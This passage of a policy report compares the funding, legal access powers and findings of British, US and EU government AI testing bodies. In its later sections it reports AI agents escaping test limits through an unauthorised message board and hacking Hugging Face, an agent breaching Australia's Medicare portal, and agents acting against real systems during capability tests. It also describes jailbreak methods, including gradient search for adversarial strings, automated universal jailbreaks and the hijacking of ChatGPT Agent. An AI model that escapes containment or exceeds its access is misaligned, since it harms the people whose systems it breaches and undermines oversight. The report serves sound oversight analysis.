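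AISI's leadership is less settled than its funding. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute's research programme, gave up that full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so AISI has kept some of her knowledge.

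### What CAISSI has, and why the published ratios differ

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which uses the centre's previous name, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's.

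Transformer and the Associated Press give different figures for CAISI's funding mostly because of a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, lent CAISI $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Transformer counted half of the loan toward 2026, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press counted only the annual appropriation from Congress. The table compares these and other US figures with AISI's budget.

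| US funding | UK funding | UK funding as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million appropriation | $89 million | 8.9 |
| $15 million, including half the loan | $89 million | 5.9 |
| $27 million, requested for 2027 | $89 million | 3.3 |
| $10 million appropriation | $142 million, if the new UK money lasts three years | 14.2 |

The figure in the first row is closer to one-ninth than one-eighth, but rounding or a different exchange rate could explain the difference. The period the loan covered ended before the US fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, so the larger gap is now more accurate unless CAISI has some of the loan left.

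The United States looks much worse in a comparison by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. The comparison gives some indication of priorities but little of need, because testing a model costs the same regardless of the size of the government.

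AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, according to Transformer. Transformer says CAISSI's staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But CAISSI has lost people, and the head of NIST has run it alongside NIST since a director resigned in 2026. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. AISI could probably cover for the loss of three senior officials, but at a centre of CAISSI's size they may be much of the leadership.

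CAISSI also seems to have produced less than AISI. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISSI. This is only a rough measure of output, since developers write the cards and CAISSI may have found problems that nobody published.

NIST also does some AI testing outside the centre. In July 2026 it unveiled a platform that grades models on data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

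### The European Union and the smaller institutes

The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, a similar number to AISI, but only one of its units concentrated on AI safety. Others worked on innovation, robotics and the rest of the AI Act. Much of the hands-on testing will probably go to contractors. In 2025 the Commission sought bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Contractors can supply skills quickly, but they may take what they learn with them when they leave, as NASA's engineers did after the Toyota investigation.

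The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission capped at 60 members. They can advise on how to evaluate a model and warn the Office about one that seems dangerous. They can also challenge a weak test, as outside reviewers challenged drafts at the Office of Technology Assessment, but part-time advisers can't replace a team that runs tests every week.

Among the smaller institutes, Singapore's is the closest to a testing laboratory. It grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University and works on testing methods, including multilingual tests. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and much of its work is funding and coordinating research. Japan's institute, also founded in 2024, brings ministries and agencies together and publishes guidance on how to evaluate models. France's, founded in 2025, is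 a network of existing public bodies, such as the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not a separate legal entity. Some of those bodies have strong technical staff who could test a model. However, none of the four institutes has shown that it can regularly test closed frontier models before release across as many risks as AISI does.

An international network has connected most of these bodies since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare methods and have run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Working together can save a small institute from inventing every test itself, and institutes may discover flaws in their methods when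 they get different results from the same model. But the network adds little to its members' total capacity because it has no laboratory of its own.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, found most of them better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation or verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, for example. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed secret testing teams. But the same imbalance is visible in the institutes, since a government can set up an office and join a network long before it has anyone who can design a bioweapons test.

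### Comparing this with what developers spend

Developers don't generally publish a separate figure for what they spend on testing, so these budgets are hard to compare with theirs. That spending would also be hard to separate from product development, because an engineer who looks for ways around a model's safeguards may be testing safety and improving the product at the same time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is about three times AISI's annual budget, although the credits cost the companies less than their face value. The laboratory's job is to detect biological threats, so accepting the credits creates little conflict of interest. AISI would face a greater conflict if it relied on credits that a developer could withdraw after a bad test result.

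The cost of a particular test is easier to estimate. In Anthropic's bacteriophage study, described earlier, 16 participants had 16 hours each. IFP assumes a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, with 1,800 working hours a year, the participants' time would cost about $50,000. Designing the task, grading the results and fixing the tools would add a good deal more, but AISI could afford to repeat a study like this. For CAISI, a few such studies in each risk area would take a noticeable share of its budget.

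### What the American proposals would buy

Several groups have estimated what a larger American centre would cost. Congress has also considered bills, but these mostly authorise spending, which only sets a limit on what Congress may later provide. The money itself comes from a separate appropriation, so a centre authorised to receive $100 million might get much less.

| Proposal | Annual funding | What the centre could do |
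|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Up to $20 million | Roughly its present work, with a firmer legal basis |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | Basic tests of the main risks |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of frontier models, and more work on Chinese ones |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | Everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it |
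| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | A larger role, including licensing auditors |
| "CAISI+" | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Advanced tests, emergency advice and its own secure computing |

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. The centre would also advise the president during an AI emergency and fund research on making models safer, so only part of its budget would go to checking developers' claims.

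IFP built its estimate from the tasks in the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The annual budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government. The remaining $32 million covers managers, support staff, contractors and computing. The budget implies a staff of roughly 185 under IFP's own rules for overheads, compared with fewer than 60 in the limited version.

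IFP expects developing tests to cost more than running them, at least at first. It argues that tests can last many years before they need major updates, so engineers could move to other work after building the first set. That seems optimistic for frontier AI, because a hacking test stops being informative once every new model passes it, and a test loses value if its contents leak into developers' training data. A government would probably have to keep paying for test development.

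As a rough estimate, suppose frontier developers release 16 important models a year, and each needs tests in four areas, such as biology, hacking, safeguards and unauthorised behaviour. If five people work on each area for three weeks, that comes to 960 person-weeks a year, or about 22 full-time staff. But releases aren't evenly spaced. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra both came in September 2026. A body with only 22 testers would have to rush in a month like that, so it would need extra staff who did research the rest of the time.

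Based on these figures, about $80 million to $100 million a year seems reasonable for a national body that regularly tests most frontier models. AISI's budget is already roughly that size, but IFP used AISI's staffing to check its own estimate, so the match between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. The eventual need could be larger, judging by older regulators. The FDA collects about 16 times AISI's budget in drug fees alone, though it reviews many more products.

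Congress is far from authorising these amounts. When members of the House science committee tried to raise the authorisation in the AI Security and Innovation Act, a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, Transformer reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan hadn't yet introduced the Great American AI Act when Transformer described its draft. Democrats' opposition to another provision had left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

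IFP therefore suggests other sources of money. NIST could redirect some of its core research budget, which is about $1.1 billion and roughly 70% flexible. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them. Congress could also create a NIST foundation to accept money from philanthropists and industry. The foundation might pay for fellowships, but it would be a poor way to fund tests of the donors' models. IFP says that CAISI's core work would still need public money.

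OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A developer could want this because good government tests would help it show that its model is safe. It may also prefer well-funded voluntary testing to regulation.

### Hiring against industry pay

IFP's calculations use a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000 was worth almost the same. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, including shares.

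The US government has some ways around its normal hiring rules. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip parts of the usual competition, which can take so long that a candidate accepts another job. Special pay scales for senior scientists go above the normal maximum, but they were capped at about $226,000 in 2025. With a larger budget, CAISI could hire more people at these salaries, but it still couldn't match an offer from OpenAI.

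Even so, both institutes have hired people from leading laboratories, so pay isn't decisive for everyone. Some researchers want to work on public safety, or to see models from several companies instead of one. But if Gailmard and Patty are right, a centre with low pay and little influence over decisions would struggle to keep such people.

Testers recruited from developers may trust a former employer too much, or hope to go back. Political suspicion can also force such hires out. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. An institute can reduce the risk of bias by keeping people off tests of a company they recently left, but this is hard when it has only two or three specialists in a subject.

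### Secure buildings and computers

Government staff can run many tests by sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers. Other tests require the model's weights, for example to study what happens inside the model as it answers. If a government holds those weights, foreign intelligence services have a reason to break in. The government's test materials may also be dangerous, especially if they concern nuclear weapons.

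A memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes an air-gapped facility, with no connection to outside networks. The facility would meet the highest of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights, a level meant to stop the most capable states. The memo cites the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories were secure enough to stop such states. Reaching that level would therefore take research as well as construction, which helps to explain why CAISI+ might cost more to set up than to run for a year.

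A government can start testing before it has a secure facility. Under the proposal, the centre would use Department of Energy laboratories in the meantime and run less sensitive tests on ordinary machines. Officials could also work on a developer's premises, though the company would then control the equipment and might be able to see which tests the officials were running. But if the secure facility never opens, the centre won't be able to hold model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, according to the memo.

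### Computing for long agent tests

Question-and-answer tests need little computing power, but tests of agents need much more because an agent may take hundreds of steps and testers have to repeat the task many times. AISI ran its hacking simulation with GPT-6 Astra about 1,000 times.

If each run uses $100 of computing, 500 runs cost $50,000. Testers need to repeat these runs with several combinations of tools and prompts because, as IFP points out, a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it. Ten combinations would cost $500,000. Doing this in four risk areas would cost $2 million per model, or $16 million a year for eight models. IFP's equipped centre would have only about $6 million a year for computing. Developers can let testers use a model free of charge, but the number of runs then depends on how much access the company gives.

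More computing power won't always make testing faster. A tester with enough chips can run 500 copies of a task at once, but if the task takes an agent two days, the test still takes two days. A three-day testing window like Apollo Research's would then leave no time to fix a mistake and start again.

Evaluators also have to find out what happened in each run. IFP notes that they must look through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it guessed an answer or failed because the question was flawed. If 500 runs produced 100 pages each, one person reading 200 pages a day would need 250 working days. Evaluators can use another model to flag suspicious passages, but they still have to check a sample by hand to learn what it misses.

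### Classified knowledge of biology and hacking

An AI researcher may be excellent at getting information about a pathogen out of a model but unable to tell whether that information would help someone make a weapon. The people who can tell often work for defence or intelligence agencies, and some of what they know is secret.

IFP expects CAISSI to design its weapons tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which would reduce the number of specialists it has to employ. But CAISSI's AI specialists would need to work closely with the departments' scientists, because a biologist who has never tested a model may set a task that the model fails for a trivial reason, such as a missing software tool, and then conclude that the model is safe. Some AI specialists therefore need security clearances, which can take months, and rooms where they can discuss secret material.

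AISI has close links to GCHQ, the British intelligence agency. Its interim director came from there, and Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Some American lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to another department, possibly Energy, which has national security expertise and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can also conflict with testing for safety. But a move would take time and might cause CAISI to lose more staff.

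### Building a model and testing one

Even $100 million a year is little compared with what it costs to develop frontier models, so governments almost certainly can't keep up in building them. But they may be able to keep up in testing them, which requires far fewer resources.

Testing frontier AI probably takes far fewer chips than training it, based on figures in a Federation of American Scientists memo. The memo cites an estimate that a secure cluster for testing and verifying frontier AI would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. The estimate is only a hypothesis, and long agent tests could require more chips, but even the high figure would have to be about 30 times too low for testing to need as many chips as Meta used. At $3 per chip per hour, renting 512 chips would cost about $13 million a year, not including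 the extra security.

Testers also don't need to be better than the developer at everything. A university team that could not have built a Volkswagen was able to measure the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road.

The objection is stronger when a claim depends on drawing out everything a model can do. Training the model further on dangerous material takes more computing power than asking it questions, and it requires skills that people mostly learn by training models. Developers have more people with these skills, who can practise on every early version. Governments can narrow this gap by having their staff train and modify smaller open-weight models, which costs a tiny fraction of what training a frontier model does. Practice on small models won't teach staff everything about large ones, so governments will probably still need help from the developer's engineers to check the hardest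 capability claims.

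## What access and legal powers do government testers have?

Even a well-funded testing body can check only what a developer shows it or what the law entitles it to see. Of the three main bodies, only the EU AI Office can legally demand a model for testing. AISI and CAISI rely on agreements with companies. In autumn 2026, the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models from two leading developers.

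### What each level of access reveals

The lowest level of access, which researchers call black-box access, lets testers send the model prompts and read its answers, as every customer can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need to see a model's inner workings and the records of how the company built and tested it.

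| Access | What it lets a tester do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Try to get past the safeguards, as a criminal would | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| Queries with safeguards removed and reasoning visible | Measure the ability itself, and look for signs that the model suspects a test | What further training would bring out |
| Further training | See what a thief could make of the model | How the model arrives at its answers |
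| Weights | Search systematically for weaknesses and study the model's internal activity | How the company trained, tested and used the model |
| Records and staff | Find omitted tests, and confirm that the tested version is the released one | Whatever nobody wrote down or will admit |

If the public version of a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, for example, the model may still be able to explain it with its safeguards removed. If it can't, further training on related material might still bring out the ability.

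Testers can search for weaknesses much more efficiently if they have the model's weights. Suppose a tester is looking for a string of 20 word fragments that will make the model comply with a dangerous request. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 fragments, there are a million ways to change one fragment of the string. A tester with only black-box access has to try these changes one by one. A tester with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates the effect of all million changes at once, and then try the few hundred that look best. A safeguard that withstands this search is probably stronger than one that withstands the same number of blind guesses.

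Testers' queries normally run on the company's servers, so a government can't safely ask classified questions about weapons. Testers also have to trust that the model they are querying is the one the company will release. An inspector could check this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights with one taken from the version in use.

### Giving deeper access safely

Companies have good reason not to send copies of their weights to every government that asks. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal ways to reduce the risk of leaks. A developer could keep the weights on its own machines and run the testers' calculations for them, returning gradients or readings from inside the model. It could also let testers work in a guarded room on its premises, under contracts that penalise leaks.

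A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware, can protect both the company's and the government's secrets. The company loads its encrypted model, the government loads its encrypted test, and the machine releases only the results both agreed on beforehand. This works best for short tests with clear scores. An agent that needs tools and days of running time is harder to run in an enclave. A tester who receives only a score also can't read the transcript to find out why the agent failed.

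Testers who get deeper access also need to contain what they are testing. In July 2026, AISI and two developers reported that agents had acted against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says AISI counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. A developer could reasonably cite these events as a reason for caution when a government asks for a model with its safeguards off.

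### The 17-day hold on British testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, it became clear that AISI also needed the US government's goodwill.

That month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Its announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that Anthropic was working with the US government to include more partners. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.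 A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense for models that can find unknown security flaws, since giving more organisations early access creates more places a model could leak from, but British hospitals and banks also have flaws to fix. The official also said the US had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra appeared in OpenAI's system card that same month, so either the US had finished reviewing Astra first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

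On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The delay is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had already withheld that model before the first report.

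Even 17 days is a long time in this field, more than five times as long as Apollo Research had with Astra. Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were on sale before the public knew about the request. It was too late for AISI to influence their release, though it could still test the public versions.

Nothing suggests that either company had a dispute with AISI. Voluntary access can end even when the tester and the developer both want it to continue, because a third party can object. The reversal allowed companies to cooperate again but did not require them to. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" but expected a fight over Britain's plans to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

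A British law would help only partly, since Parliament can't force an American company to break American law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the US government and the company a reason to settle such disputes quickly. But companies might then release some models in Britain late or never.

### A voluntary American framework

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Thirty days would be enough for the three weeks of testing assumed in the staffing estimate above, but that is the maximum, so a company could offer three days and still be within the framework. The administration has declined to release the framework's details.

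The government has also shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* criticises the export-control power as an opaque "kill switch" and calls on Congress to hold that power to the same standards as other AI rules.

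A company has a strong reason to volunteer for tests if a government letter can make it withdraw its best product. CAISSI's access may therefore be more secure than AISI's, even though neither has a statute behind it. The June withdrawal may also help explain why Anthropic appears to have complied with the September request. But nobody outside the government can tell what test result would trigger another withdrawal, and the next administration could use the same power differently or not at all.

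### What the EU can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information about a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models). It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

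For example, European officials who doubted Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos could demand the raw results and, if those didn't settle the question, access to the model. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but would not change the date for these enforcement powers. Four months of enforcement is too little time to show how companies will respond to a contested request.

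Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which software sends queries, and through other appropriate technical means, including source code. It does not name model weights, so a developer could argue that queries are enough. The Act mostly concerns models on the EU market, so it is better suited to checking a released model than to delaying an unreleased one. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

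Still, the EU is an exception. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU and Britain but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no jurisdiction that required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

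### California and New York

The leading American state laws require companies to disclose information but don't let officials test anything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Because the threshold is based on computing rather than ability, a developer that finds more efficient training methods could build a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

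New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped this ban and was closer to California's law, then signed it in December 2025. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states face opposition from President Trump, who ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

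| Jurisdiction | Can officials demand a model for testing? | Must developers report incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, under Article 92 | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| United States, federal | No, but the government has forced a withdrawal | Yes, according to an October statement by Trump's AI task force |
| California | No | Yes, within 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | Yes, within 72 hours |
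| United Kingdom | No | No |

### The gaps in Britain

Two days after the Telegraph's report, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearing evidence on AI safety. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI appeared last.

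The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and the third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee praises AISI but stresses that it "is not a regulator". The committee argues that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

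A right of access would fill only the second gap the committee identified. If AISI found that a model was more dangerous than its developer had said, somebody would still have to decide whether the difference mattered. The committee says that Britain has no definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds (the first gap) and that nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment (the seventh). Like Ashton Carter in 1984, AISI could have a sound technical finding but no official standard to compare it with.

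The committee acknowledges that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A separate parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that the law doesn't target those who create AI systems.

One argument against compulsion is that, if McCarty's model of self-regulation applies, developers who expect AISI's findings to be used against them may run fewer tests of their own or share less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI do work that depends less on early access, such as helping to set requirements for private testing firms and researching how to identify and trace AI agents. This would protect AISI from another White House request, but it wouldn't let Britain assess a model independently before release.

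The government has not yet committed to new access powers. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" in a September letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. Governments normally have two months to answer a committee report, so a formal response is due in January 2027.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree on, including quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will pursue them through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so AISI still depends on companies to invite it.

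### Evaluators inside the companies

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would give the government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

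An evaluator inside the company could check claims about its processes, for instance by looking in OpenAI's logs for the pause in internal workloads that the company reported. The evaluator might also learn of an awkward test result at the time, instead of finding it missing from a system card months later.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford inspectors and long assessments more easily than new competitors can, so rules proposed by a market leader deserve some suspicion. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, for instance by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier, but it doesn't show that inspections would find nothing.

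Evaluators could also grow too close to the companies they work in. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long they can stay at one site. Boeing's case suggests that who employs the evaluators matters too, because the people checking the 737 MAX for the FAA were on Boeing's payroll. Evaluators would also need a right to report what they see. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

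### Models that never leave the company

Pre-deployment testing usually means testing before public release, but the company may have been using the model for months by then. Its staff may give the model access to code, computers and research that no customer would get. In a letter of 29 November, AISI warned Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. If so, some of the most consequential uses of a model happen before any government tester sees it.

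The law covers this period poorly. The EU AI Act focuses on models placed on the market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting its computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, so the AI Office may learn that a model exists before its release. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But the companies write these summaries, and the office is poorly placed to judge them.

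The fourth gap the Commons committee identified is the lack of controls on internal deployment, training and containment. A right to test models before release would not close that gap unless it also applied to models in internal use. Amodei's proposed waiting period is one of the few ideas that address internal use. It would begin before a model started work on its successor and could give testers two or three months.

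### Incidents that governments hear about late

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, describes the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter asking the government whether its reporting rules were adequate. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible.

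The Australian government waited much longer to learn of another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, but the government didn't hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a minor breach matters to testers because it shows how an agent behaves outside a simulation, and anyone judging OpenAI's claims about its agents between June and September lacked that evidence.

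A reporting duty might not have covered the Medicare breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that gets into a government database and injures nobody could fall outside this definition. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count.

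Governments have started to ask for more incident reporting. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. But the bill mainly covers organisations that are attacked, and they may not know that the attacker was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. Hugging Face, for example, could report the break-in to its systems, but it was OpenAI that identified its own models as the attackers.

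## What have government tests found that developers had not reported?

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, even though it had no legal right to see any model. Some results showed that a developer was wrong or had missed something, while others confirmed what the developer had already announced. Many can't be compared with any developer's claim because the details are private. CAISI has published less than AISI, and much of its published work is about Chinese models.

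### Two years of results in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was the institute's first public analysis of trends since it began testing in November 2023. It draws on question sets, long written tasks, simulated networks for agents to attack, specialists' attempts to break safeguards, and experiments measuring how much a model helps people.

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs in relevant fields scored 38%. Models overtook them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But they still struggled to design plasmids (rings of DNA that genetic engineers use) from start to finish, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

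Models completed about half of the hacking tasks that AISI rated as apprentice level, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience. In AISI's simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had no evidence of a model trying this unprompted.

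These scores are now a year old, and they were never much use for checking a particular company's claim, because AISI aimed to show trends, not to compare models or developers. It also withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. An official could not use the published results to find out whether one developer had understated its model's knowledge of pathogens.

### Breaking safeguards

AISI's results on safeguards are easier to compare with what companies say. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

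Developers would therefore be wrong to call their safeguards unbreakable, but they could well be right that their safeguards are getting stronger, which is the claim they usually make. In February 2026, however, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many different requests) against the best-defended systems. The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard is a less reassuring measure of safety once software can do that work.

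In 2025, CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. According to NIST, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. But CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

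Anthropic has also written that the two institutes' work "materially improved the security of our systems". Companies have a reason to be generous with such praise, since it suggests that their products have passed a demanding inspection. But in the ChatGPT Agent case, CAISI found flaws that the developer's own engineers had dismissed.

This makes it harder to explain why recent OpenAI and Anthropic system cards credit AISI, but not CAISSI, with finding vulnerabilities. Lack of skill seems unlikely to be the reason, but CAISSI's much smaller staff may have had less time for this work.

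### Hacking tests that confirmed the warnings

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, outsiders had reason to wonder how much of this was marketing. AISI could check for itself because it had built several cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks) and had already run other companies' models on them.

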